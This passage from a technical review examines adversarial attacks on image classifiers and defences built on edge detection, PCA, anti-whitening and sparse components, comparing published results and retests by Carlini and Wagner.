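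The paper's other attacks leave the same gap. The Boundary attack needs only the system's final labels, so Borji could have run it on the complete system, including Canny. Judging by the tables, he instead ran it on networks without edge recomputation and added the recomputation afterwards. Accuracy on 500 MNIST digits then rose from 0% to 94.5%. Like DeepFool, this attack stops just past the point where the label changes, so almost any later processing can change the label back. Borji also trained substitute networks to copy the defended ones and attacked the substitutes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they classified at most 0.8% of clean images correctly, against 0.5% for guessing, so an attacker could learn little from them about the networks they copied.

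Borji's results across ten datasets do agree with those of Sun and colleagues on where edges are useful. On pictures of cats and dogs, a classifier that used only edges was much more robust than one that used only images. Edges brought no significant gain in telling 16 breeds of dog apart, which he thinks may depend more on texture than on shape. On CIFAR-10, his classifier trained on plain Canny maps reached only 49.0% clean accuracy, compared with 67.85% for Sun and colleagues' classifier trained on Robust Canny maps. The networks and detector settings were different, so one paper's results for "Canny edges" may be a poor guide to another's.

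### Fooling learned edge detectors

Neural networks such as RCF and HED produce better edge maps than Canny. They can leave out the texture of grass and detect the faint line between a mountain and the sky. This makes them attractive for an edge-based classifier, but *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (Cosgrove and Yuille, 2019) showed that an attacker can easily manipulate them.

The attacks on HED used 200 photographs on which people had marked the true boundaries. Each attack took ten gradient steps. The F-score measured HED's performance by combining the share of detected edges that are real with the share of real edges detected, and it equals 1 for a perfect map. The most effective attack aimed to invert the whole map, removing edges where they existed and adding them everywhere else.

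| Budget (out of 255) | Invert the map | Remove edges | Add edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 0.702 | 0.684 |
| 8 | 0.332 | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| 16 | 0.312 | 0.573 | 0.580 |

They could also make HED draw a pattern of their choice, unrelated to the photograph. Creating false edges was easier than removing real ones. The attacks usually failed to erase clear, high-contrast edges, such as the leg of a buffalo, but were better at erasing boundaries that are hard to recognise without the surrounding scene. HED makes separate predictions at five depths in the network, and the shallowest was the hardest to attack. Cosgrove and Yuille suggest that deeper layers are more vulnerable because each of their outputs depends on a larger part of the image and on more of the network's parameters, which gives an attacker more ways to change it. HED's ability to use context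 makes it better than Canny on ordinary photographs, but may therefore also make it easier to fool.

These perturbations also affected ordinary ImageNet classifiers that have no edge-detection step. When Cosgrove and Yuille used a budget of 16/255 to alter images so that HED's maps filled with false edges, VGG16's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 14.3% and ResNet50's from 75.6% to 35.0%. HED is built on VGG16, which helps to explain VGG16's larger drop, but ResNet50 has a different design. ResNet50 still scored 71.4% when they randomly shuffled the pixels of a very similar perturbation, so the perturbation's structure mattered, not just its size. A direct attack on VGG16 with the same settings reduced that network's accuracy to 2.3% but also left ResNet50 at 71.4%.

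Transfer failed in the opposite direction, as perturbations built against a ResNet18 classifier did not change HED's F-score. Testing a defence based on learned edges only with images that fool a classifier could therefore make the edge detector wrongly appear robust.

Cosgrove and Yuille also tested a ResNet50 trained partly on stylised images, which relies more on shape. It did better than the ordinary ResNet50 on images with added false edges (48.8% versus 35.0%) but worse under an attack that simply maximised HED's error (41.0% versus 46.2%).

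### Using an edge filter as the attack

Edge detection can also serve the attacker. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, started from the observation that maps of the pixels that most influence a classifier often look like edge maps. If edges resemble the loss gradient, an attacker might use them in its place and would not need access to the model. Their simplest attack runs the Sobel kernels over an image and subtracts a multiple of the resulting edge strength:

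x′ = x − μ · √(Gx² + Gy²).

Warnecke and Rieck tested the edge attack on VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using 5,000 test images. The attack fooled all three networks, but the edges contributed little. Random noise of the same overall strength worked better on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception-v3. They caution that noise alters every pixel, whereas the edge attack leaves much of the image almost untouched.

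Learning the filter's weights gave better results. Training a small filter on 100 images raised the success rate on VGG-13 from 27% to 56% at the same perturbation strength. This attack needs access to a model during training, but the finished filter works on any image in one pass and transfers fairly well to other networks. The perturbations were large, with a typical change of about 25 grey levels out of 255 at the strength used for most comparisons, roughly three times the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

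None of these networks used edge maps, and subtracting Sobel output would be a poor way to attack one that did. For example, a vertical edge between areas of brightness 100 and 140 has a strength of 160 at the pixels on either side of the boundary. With μ = 0.1, the attack darkens each of these pixels by 16, to 84 and 124. The strength on the dark side falls to 96, but on the bright side it rises to 224, because that pixel now lies between values of 84 and 140. With thresholds of 100 and 200 and no blur, Canny would class the edge as weak before the attack and strong after it. The attack changes the photograph most at its edges, but this edge stays in the map and becomes harder to remove.

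## Building a classifier on fewer dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) represents an image as a weighted sum of the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the training images. Unlike Canny's algorithm, it lets an attacker compute an exact gradient, so it can protect a classifier from an informed attacker only by increasing the smallest change to an image that would alter its label.

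### Finding the components

Write each image x as a list of n pixel values, and let x̄ be the average of N training images. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

Its diagonal holds the variance of each pixel value, and the other entries measure how closely two pixels rise and fall together. The principal components are n directions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, that satisfy

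C · uⱼ = λⱼ · uⱼ.

The number λⱼ is the variance of the training images along uⱼ, and u₁ is the direction with the largest variance.

If an image has only two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, its principal components are (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 1. A defender who keeps only the first component, in which both pixels brighten together, keeps 90% of the variance. If the pixels are 6 and 4 above their averages, PCA changes both values to 5. It removes a perturbation that adds 1 to one pixel and subtracts 1 from the other, but leaves a perturbation that adds 1 to both unchanged.

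After choosing k components, the defender can compute the coordinates

zⱼ = uⱼᵀ(x − x̄), for j from 1 to k,

and train the classifier on those k numbers. Alternatively, the defender can map the coordinates back to a full-size image,

x̂ = x̄ + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_k u_k,

and train on that. The short list is quicker to train on. The full-size image suits a convolutional network, whose filters expect neighbouring pixels to belong together.

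Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed PCA as a defence for several kinds of classifier in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They note that both versions of the defence produce the same linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries and whose training penalises large weights. Neural networks may differ between the two versions, because their training starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions.

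### Choosing how many components to keep

A common rule is to keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the total variance, (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ). MNIST digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and Bhagoji and colleagues needed 331 components to keep 99% of the variance. But PCA doesn't use the labels, so the components with the most variance aren't necessarily the most useful for telling a 3 from a 7. The defender therefore has to measure how each k affects accuracy.

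Bhagoji and colleagues did this for a linear SVM and for a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The table gives clean accuracy on MNIST.

| Components kept | Neural network | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| No PCA | 97.47% | 91.52% |
| 784 (all) | 97.32% | 91.54% |
| 331 | 97.35% | 91.37% |
| 100 | 97.36% | 90.89% |
| 80 | 97.25% | 90.64% |
| 60 | 97.38% | 90.47% |
| 40 | 96.71% | 89.03% |

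Keeping all 784 components loses no information, yet the network's accuracy changes by 0.15 percentage points. Differences of that size probably come from retraining, so the network loses almost nothing until k falls below 60. The SVM declines earlier and loses 2.5 points by k = 40. (The paper's summary of results gives the SVM's loss at k = 80 as 0.22%, but that is the network's loss. The SVM loses 0.88 points.)

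Other data compress less well. Bhagoji and colleagues also used a set of smartphone motion recordings, each with 561 measurements, from which a classifier identifies one of six activities, such as walking upstairs or sitting. An SVM reached 96.67% accuracy without PCA, 94.37% with 70 components and 91.11% with 30.

The computation is modest for small images. Finding the components takes time proportional to n²N + n³, but the defender does it only once. Each new image then needs about n·k multiplications, or 31,360 for an MNIST digit with k = 40.

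### Why low-variance components help an attacker

A linear classifier with weights w and offset b decides between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has an L2 length of

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

and points along w. Large weights therefore bring the boundary closer unless they raise the score by as much.

We can measure x and w along the principal components. If one component's standard deviation is a tenth of another's, the classifier must give it ten times the weight for both to have the same influence on the score. In general, equal influence requires weights proportional to 1/√λⱼ. Natural images vary little along a low-variance component, so the large weight does no harm on clean data, but an attacker can move an image much further along it than natural images go.

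Suppose an image has two components, x = (1, 0.1), and the classifier has weights w = (1, 10) and no offset. Each component contributes 1 to the score, for a total of 2. The length of w is √101, or about 10.05, so the nearest boundary point is 2/10.05 = 0.199 away. The perturbation that reaches it is about (−0.020, −0.198), almost all along the second component.

If the defender drops the second component, the score is 1 and the boundary is a distance of 1 away. The old perturbation lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98. An attacker who knows about the change must use (−1, 0), which is five times as long as the old perturbation. Dropping the component helps against both attackers, but much more against the one who doesn't know about it.

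Dropping the second component doesn't help every image. For x = (0.1, 0.1), the distance to the boundary falls from 0.109 to 0.1, because the second component supplied most of the score. For x = (−0.5, 0.1), the score goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the classifier changes its answer without any attack. PCA is a good defence when the dropped components add a lot to the length of w but little to the scores of most images.

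Bhagoji and colleagues checked whether real weights follow this pattern. In a linear SVM trained on MNIST, many low-variance components had large weights, and weights tended to fall as variance rose. The main exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it lines up with the difference between the class averages. When they trained the SVM on only the leading components, most of the relationship between variance and weight disappeared.

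*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the extreme case, a direction in which natural images do not vary at all. The paper added increasing multiples of such a direction to the weights of a classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same, but the classifier became increasingly vulnerable to small perturbations along that direction. MNIST has such directions because the pixels near the border are always black.

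Such weaknesses can also arise by accident. Plain gradient descent changes a network's first-layer weights only along directions that appear in the training images, so the weights on a pixel that is always black keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. PCA removes these directions without reducing accuracy on images like those in the training set.

Bhagoji and colleagues argue that adding a linear dimensionality-reduction step can help because ordinary training doesn't lead a classifier to ignore low-variance components, even though SVMs and neural networks already begin with a linear step and could learn to do so. Training optimizes accuracy on clean images, so the classifier learns to use low-variance components that improve that accuracy even slightly.

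### Does a smaller input make attacks harder?

Another argument for reducing dimensions comes from the linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where an attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, with m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixel values. Images with more pixel values should therefore be easier to attack. Leibovitz (2020) uses this argument in *The Dimension Effect on Adversarial Learning Phenomena* to justify PCA and several other ways of simplifying an image.

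The argument assumes that m stays the same as n grows, but m can change. Suppose a defender enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with four identical copies. A linear classifier can produce the same scores as before by giving each copy a quarter of the original weight. The number of terms quadruples, the average weight falls to a quarter, and ε·m·n doesn't change. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s to 200 × 200 pixels multiplied the dimension by more than 50 but, as this predicts, did not make the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier any less visible.

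Neural network weights shrink more slowly than that as n grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard practice sets the starting weights at a typical size of 1/√n. The shift is then proportional to ε·n/√n = ε·√n, so vulnerability grows with the square root of the dimension. Going from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies n by 64 and the vulnerability by 8.

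Their proof covers networks before training. To test whether the pattern persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to four sizes by copying pixels and trained a similar network on each size. Vulnerability still grew roughly with √n. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this dependence, and a large enough training budget removed it, though by then clean accuracy had begun to fall. Because the enlarged images contained no new information, the extra vulnerability came from the networks rather than the images.

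*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also found that an ordinary classifier was far easier to attack when trained on enlarged MNIST digits. But CIFAR-10 pictures of about the same dimension were much easier to attack than the enlarged digits, so image complexity matters too. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally falls as inputs grow, but very small inputs were less robust under every attack tested except C&W.

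Results on real photographs at different resolutions are also mixed. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks on three collections. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell about sixfold from the smallest food photographs to the largest, and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to their generators.

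These are squared changes, so the typical change to a pixel fell by factors of about 2.4 and 4.8. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, and L2 length combines the changes across all of them. The L2 length of the perturbation needed for the food photographs rises from about 2.0 to 5.2, so the larger photographs are harder to attack by this measure. Whether a large input is a weakness therefore depends on the norm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend they found comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

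Even where extra pixels help the attacker, PCA doesn't remove them. It helps by removing directions with large weights. A classifier that uses 40 components of an MNIST digit still receives an image in which the attacker can change all 784 pixels. If a component is spread evenly over the image, so that each entry of uⱼ is +1/28 or −1/28, changing every pixel by 0.03 in the matching direction moves the image's coordinate along that component by 784 × 0.03/28 = 0.84, whether or not the defender has dropped the other 744 components.

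Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training on full-size photographs gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness than PGD training on shrunken versions, even though shrinking reduces the number of values the network receives. They used about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, at 256 × 256 pixels.

### Linear classifiers under attack

For a linear SVM, an attacker who knows the defence can calculate the shortest successful perturbation exactly. Let B be the PCA matrix, w_y the SVM's weights for the correct class and w_t its weights for a wrong class t. For each wrong class, the attacker computes v = Bᵀ(w_t − w_y) and finds the distance along v to the boundary between that class and the correct one. The smallest of these distances is the length of the shortest successful perturbation.

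Bhagoji and colleagues used this attack on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the label of an image the system had classified correctly. Without PCA, the attack succeeded on 99% of images at an L2 budget of 0.5, a typical change of about 5 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. With PCA reducing the images to 80 components, its success rate depended on what the attacker knew.

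- An unaware attacker, who built the images against the SVM without PCA, succeeded on 2%.
- A white-box attacker succeeded on 19.75%.

The unaware attacker succeeds a tenth as often as the white-box attacker because much of the unaware attacker's perturbation is in components that PCA drops. Keeping more components weakens the defence even against the unaware attacker, who at a budget of 1.0 succeeded on 3.4% of images with 80 components, 5.9% with 100 and 56.7% with 331. The usual rule of keeping 99% of the variance would therefore have kept most of the components that this attack exploits.

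The white-box result is still a large improvement. Combined with the clean accuracies, it means that robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 rises from about 1% to about 73%. For most classifiers, such a figure would only be an upper bound, but here no attack within the budget can do better, because the calculation finds the nearest boundary exactly. (It also lets pixel values go slightly below 0 or above 1, which can only help the attacker.)

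The gain also shows in the size of the perturbation the white-box attacker needs. Fooling the SVM on half of the test images took a budget of 0.16 without PCA and 0.95 with 80 components, almost six times as much. Reaching a success rate of 86.6% took 0.3 without PCA and 1.75 with 40 components. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the best compromise on MNIST is between 60 and 80 components, because keeping more barely improves clean accuracy and keeping fewer adds essentially no robustness.

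On the motion recordings, the white-box attack at a budget of 0.5 succeeded on 77.3% of examples without PCA and on 48.3% with 70 components. The budget needed to reach 90% success rose from 0.65 to 0.93, an increase of about 1.4 times, though the paper describes it as twofold. PCA also lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Its advantage on MNIST therefore doesn't carry over in full to other data, even with the same type of classifier.

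PCA cuts the unaware attacker's success fiftyfold, from 99% to 2%, but at the same budget it cuts the white-box attacker's success only fivefold. The paper's claim that PCA cuts attack success by around 2 to 50 times "even in the face of a white-box adversary" therefore needs some care.

A heavier penalty on large weights might have achieved part of the same gain. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary penalty in SVM training already discourages the use of components that help only marginally. But it discourages the use of every component, including those that contribute most to accuracy. Adversarial training, the other alternative, had very little effect on their linear SVMs.

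### Neural networks under attack

The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so no formula gives the shortest perturbation. Bhagoji and colleagues used FGSM, the C&W attack and an L2 version of FGSM that moves the image along the gradient itself,

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂.

They inserted PCA as a fixed linear layer at the start of the network, so their white-box attacks used the true gradient of the whole system. The table shows attack success on MNIST for the network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

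| White-box attack | Budget | Without PCA | With 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 version of FGSM | L2 of 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| L2 version of FGSM | L2 of 1.5 | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| FGSM | L∞ of 0.05 | 41.6% | 10.1% |
| FGSM | L∞ of 0.11 | 91.6% | 48.9% |
| C&W | L2 of 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| C&W | L2 of 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |

PCA raises robust accuracy in every row but lowers clean accuracy by 0.76 points. C&W is much more effective than the single-step attack against both the defended and undefended networks. Under C&W at a budget of 1.0, PCA raises robust accuracy from about 34% to about 68%. At a budget of 1.5, robust accuracy with PCA is 35%. Unlike the figures for the SVM, these robust accuracies are only upper bounds.

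The gain is also smaller for the network than for the SVM. To fool the network on 90% of images, C&W needed a budget of 1.5 without PCA and 2.16 with it, an increase of 44%. The SVM had more to gain because it was much more fragile without PCA. Reducing the data to 40 components made it roughly as robust as the undefended network, since an attacker then needed a budget of 1.75 to fool it on 86.6% of images.

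Bhagoji and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows neither the network's design nor the defence. They built adversarial images with the L2 version of FGSM on the network above and tested them on a larger one with three hidden layers of 200 units. At a budget of 1.5, the images fooled the larger network 51.2% of the time without PCA and 13.2% of the time with PCA using 40 components.

None of these networks was convolutional, although convolutional networks are the usual choice for images and reach higher accuracy on MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried PCA with a convolutional network that had 98.91% accuracy on clean images, but reported only a marginal improvement in security. They suspect that PCA removes local detail that convolutional filters need. Carlini and Wagner later retested the defence with this weakness in mind.

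Another possible explanation comes from the variance argument. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can easily learn to rely on faint patterns spread across the whole digit. A convolutional filter covers a few neighbouring pixels and applies the same weights everywhere, which makes many of those patterns hard to use. If a convolutional network already places little weight on the low-variance components, removing them helps little. Bhagoji and colleagues did not test this explanation.

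### Shrinking components instead of dropping them

PCA treats component k as fully useful and component k + 1 as worthless. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps every component but shrinks those with low variance. They call it anti-whitening, because whitening is the common practice of rescaling components to equal variance. Each coordinate becomes

zⱼ′ = λⱼ^(c/2) · zⱼ,

where a larger c widens the gap between strong and weak components.

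Anti-whitening increases the penalty for using weak components. Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, and c = 2. Anti-whitening leaves the first alone and shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size. If the second component originally had a weight of 10, it now needs a weight of 1,000 to have the same influence. SVM training penalises the square of each weight, so the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000,000. Ordinary PCA is equivalent to an infinite penalty on using the dropped components.

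On the network with two hidden layers, the two methods performed similarly under the L2 version of FGSM.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success at 1.0 | Attack success at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.47% | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| PCA, 40 components | 96.71% | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| Anti-whitening, c = 2 | 97.32% | 17.1% | 34.4% |

Anti-whitening loses less clean accuracy and does better at the larger budget, but there is no real difference at the smaller one. Bhagoji and colleagues report this white-box comparison only for a single-step attack, so the ranking could change under C&W.

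Anti-whitening is also easier to undo by accident. It loses no information, so a network can cancel it during training by learning larger first-layer weights. A standard preprocessing step that rescales every input to the same variance would cancel it before training starts. Dropping components rules out both problems.

### Larger images and fixed patterns

The covariance matrix becomes unwieldy as images grow. It has about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit, but about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Software can find the leading components without building the whole matrix, but it can find at most N − 1 directions of variation in N training images centred on their average.

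Leibovitz applied PCA to the INTEL collection, which has 17,034 photographs of six kinds of scene, including forests, glaciers and streets. Each photograph has 150 × 150 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 67,500 values in total. The training set had only 6,813 photographs, far fewer than the number of values, so at least 89% of directions showed no variation in training. PCA dropped these directions even when set to keep 99.9% of the variance. Leibovitz then mapped each photograph's remaining components back to a full-size picture and trained a convolutional network on these pictures.

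The attack used FGSM to create adversarial images against a network without any defence. At an L∞ budget of 0.07, or about 18 grey levels, that network's accuracy was 25.4%, while the network trained on PCA images reached 53.9%. Reducing each picture to 20 colours gave 60.5%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, the undefended network scored 41.2% and the best single method 58.5%. Leibovitz then trained another model to combine the predictions of networks that used different methods, which raised accuracy to 63%.

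These gains don't contradict the marginal improvement that Bhagoji and colleagues found for a convolutional network, because the attacker here was unaware of the defence. As with image quilting, part of the gain may come from retraining alone. The published code also seems to save the adversarial INTEL pictures as JPEG files, which could have weakened the attack before it reached any network.

A defender can avoid learning components from data by choosing the patterns in advance. Any image can be written as a sum

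x = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ,

where b₁ to bₙ are fixed patterns, or basis functions, and the coefficients a₁ to aₙ give the amount of each. Cosine waves of different widths are one choice. Wavelets, which are short ripples at different positions and scales, are another. Broad patterns tend to carry most of a photograph's variance and fine ones very little, so dropping fine patterns does roughly what PCA does without a covariance matrix.

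Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, compared several defences of this kind. Low-pass filtering keeps only the broad waves, and a low-resolution wavelet approximation keeps only the coarse ripples. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks and rounds the coefficients of the waves in each, usually more roughly for fine waves. They also tested PCA itself and soft-thresholding, which replaces each coefficient a with

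sign(a) · max(|a| − T, 0).

With a threshold of T = 5, soft-thresholding turns a coefficient of 1 into 0, and the result is still 0 if an attacker raises the coefficient to 3. But it turns a coefficient of 20 into 15, and if an attacker raises that one to 22, the result is 17, so the full change of 2 survives. Soft-thresholding adapts to each picture by keeping whatever is strong in it, including a fine pattern such as a striped shirt. An attacker who knows the defence can therefore put the perturbation in coefficients that are already large.

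Shaham and colleagues tested these defences with three attacks and different levels of attacker knowledge. JPEG tended to do best in most settings, while soft-thresholding did well in some cases and reduced clean accuracy less. But BPDA defeats JPEG, so JPEG's lead is not evidence of lasting security. The linear methods take even less effort to defeat. Low-pass filtering, like PCA, applies a fixed matrix to the image, and an attacker can restrict the perturbation to the patterns that matrix keeps.

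## Attacking a classifier trained on fewer dimensions

Because PCA is linear, a short calculation shows exactly how much it limits an informed attacker.

### Why a projection hides nothing

Let B be the matrix whose k rows are the kept components, so that the classifier receives the coordinates z = B(x − x̄). The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Bᵀ · ∇_z L.

The attacker computes the gradient of the inner classifier with respect to its k inputs and multiplies it by Bᵀ. The result is an image-sized pattern that is a weighted sum of the kept components. If the defender maps the coordinates back to a full-size image before classifying it, the attacker multiplies by BᵀB instead, which is just as easy to compute.

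Now take any perturbation δ, wherever it came from, and split it into the part inside the kept subspace, δ_keep = BᵀBδ, and the remainder, δ_drop. The rows of B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so BBᵀ is the identity matrix and

B · δ_keep = BBᵀBδ = Bδ.

The classifier therefore receives the same coordinates whether the attacker adds δ or only δ_keep. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

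‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ_keep‖₂² + ‖δ_drop‖₂².

The part of a perturbation that PCA keeps has the same effect on the classifier as the whole perturbation and is never longer. The attacker can also produce any change d in the coordinates by adding Bᵀd, which has the same length as d, to the image. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the L2 distance from an image to the nearest misclassified image therefore equals the distance from its coordinates to the nearest misclassified point in the k-dimensional space. PCA can improve robustness only by leading the inner classifier to learn boundaries further from the data.

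The claim about length does not always hold for L∞. Suppose an image has two pixels and the defender keeps the single component (0.8, 0.6). A perturbation of (ε, ε) has a kept part of (1.12ε, 0.84ε), which exceeds an L∞ budget of ε. With 784 pixels and an unfavourable component, the largest change to any pixel can grow more than fourteenfold. The attacker can still use the original perturbation, which stays within the L∞ budget even though it includes a part in the dropped components.

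Limits on pixel values can also make an attack somewhat harder than the distance between coordinates suggests. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0 (black) and 0.5, and the defender keeps only the direction (1, 1)/√2. The perturbation (0, −0.4) is allowed. Its component in that direction, (−0.2, −0.2), is shorter and would affect the classifier equally, but it would make the first pixel darker than black, so the attacker has to use the longer perturbation.

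Dimensionality reduction can remove adversarial noise that lies outside the subspace it keeps, but an attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to add noise there. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents the technique as useful for isolating adversarial noise and potentially eliminating it.

### Carlini and Wagner's retest

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the PCA defence of Bhagoji and colleagues. They rebuilt its fully connected network and trained 26 versions on MNIST, each keeping between 9 and 784 components. They then ran the C&W attack on each complete system to produce a chosen wrong label, and compared the average L2 length of the perturbations.

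Accuracy was at least 97% for every model with more than 25 components and lower for those with fewer than 25. The model with exactly 25 was the hardest of these to attack, requiring perturbations nearly three times as long as those needed for the model that kept all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to attack, and one undefended network was also more accurate, at 99.5%.

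The convolutional network in this comparison differs in its design as well as in not using PCA, so Carlini and Wagner also projected each digit onto the leading principal components, mapped it back to a full-size image and trained a convolutional network on the results. With at least 25 components, this network reached 99% accuracy, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original digits.

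Bhagoji and colleagues had claimed that PCA forces an attacker to make larger changes, not that it makes a classifier immune. For fully connected networks, the retest supports them. It even found a larger gain than the 44% in their own C&W test. (The figures are not directly comparable, since that test kept 40 components and counted any wrong label as a success.)

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence is not secure against white-box attacks and that limiting an attacker to the leading components is not effective. "Not effective" is too strong for a method that nearly tripled the required perturbation in one kind of network. It is fair for someone choosing an image classifier, though, because they would get better accuracy and robustness from a convolutional network without PCA. The results support the claim that PCA makes some classifiers harder to attack, but not its use to protect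 image classifiers in general.

### Sparse components and adversarial training

Ordinary principal components usually give some weight to most of the pixels that vary. Sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero, so each component depends on only a few pixels. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compared the two in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, using MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. They kept 100 to 200 components, and on MNIST each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels.

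Their theory starts from a linear classifier with two classes and weights a on the coordinates. Let m be the amount by which an image's score lies on the correct side of zero. No perturbation can change the label if its size is below

m / ‖Bᵀa‖₂ in L2, or m / ‖Bᵀa‖₁ in L∞,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The L2 guarantee is the usual distance to a linear boundary. With ordinary PCA, ‖Bᵀa‖₂ equals ‖a‖₂, so the number of dropped components doesn't enter it at all.

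Steunou and colleagues argue that setting weights to zero reduces both denominators. The argument is convincing for L∞. The absolute weights of a component of length 1 add up to at most about 6 if it uses 39 pixels, but can add up to 28 if it uses all 784. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.1 can therefore move the sparse coordinate by at most about 0.6, and the dense one by up to 2.8. The classifier could undo some of this advantage by learning larger weights.

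For L2 attacks, the argument doesn't follow from the paper's definition of sparse PCA, which fixes the length of every component at 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can move a coordinate by up to ε under either sparse or ordinary PCA. Sparse components also need not be at right angles to each other, so one perturbation may move several coordinates at once by more than it could with ordinary PCA.

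The experiments used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, and the results fit this reading fairly well. On MNIST, under FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA, and the gap was even wider under PGD-40. Under L2 attacks on MNIST, the two methods performed similarly for small perturbations and differed only for larger ones. On the aeroplanes and frogs, sparse PCA had a clearer advantage under L2, which the guarantee for linear classifiers doesn't explain.

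Steunou and colleagues show that sparse components resist these attacks better than dense ones. But they don't report results for the same network without PCA, so their tests don't show whether either is better than using the pixels directly. They also don't compare their results with those of a convolutional network, although that comparison undermined the earlier defence.

PCA can also weaken adversarial training, a stronger defence. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) built the projection into a network's input layer, so that PGD-40 attacked through it, and widened the other layers to keep the network's capacity constant. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, adversarially trained networks with PCA lost significant clean and robust accuracy compared with ordinarily trained networks.

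The paper's explanation is that PCA minimises the distance from the data to a flat surface, whereas adversarial training increases it. But PCA minimises the distance to the subspace it keeps, while adversarial training increases the distance to a different surface, the classifier's decision boundary. A simpler possibility is that adversarial training already teaches a network to ignore fragile directions, so PCA mainly removes information the network could have used safely.

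### Looking for attacks in the dropped components

A defender can also use the low-variance components to detect adversarial images. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that these images have unusually large coordinates along those components. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training images, which magnifies small deviations. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001 and a perturbation adds 0.01, the rescaled coordinate increases by 10.

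Their detector measures the variance among the last rescaled coordinates of an image, from the 700th onwards on MNIST and from the 2,500th onwards on CIFAR-10. The table shows the probability that an adversarial image gets a higher score than a clean one, where 50% is chance.

| Dataset | FGSM | Repeated small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |

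Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty to the attack that kept this variance close to its normal value. The attack then produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST effect and traced it to the black border pixels, which exist because the digits are centred in a larger grid. The last 74 components are concentrated on those pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks brighten the border slightly, and dividing this change by a near-zero standard deviation makes it enormous. This would explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel measured FGSM digits at more than 10 billion standard deviations from the normal score.

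On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Their test differed in two ways from the one that gave 92.8% in the table, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They used an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial image, which should leave a fainter trace than FGSM. They also averaged the size of each coordinate over many images, apparently without rescaling it, which could hide differences that the original detector would pick up. So the border explains the perfect scores on MNIST, but the earlier CIFAR-10 results may reflect a real trace left by simpler attacks.

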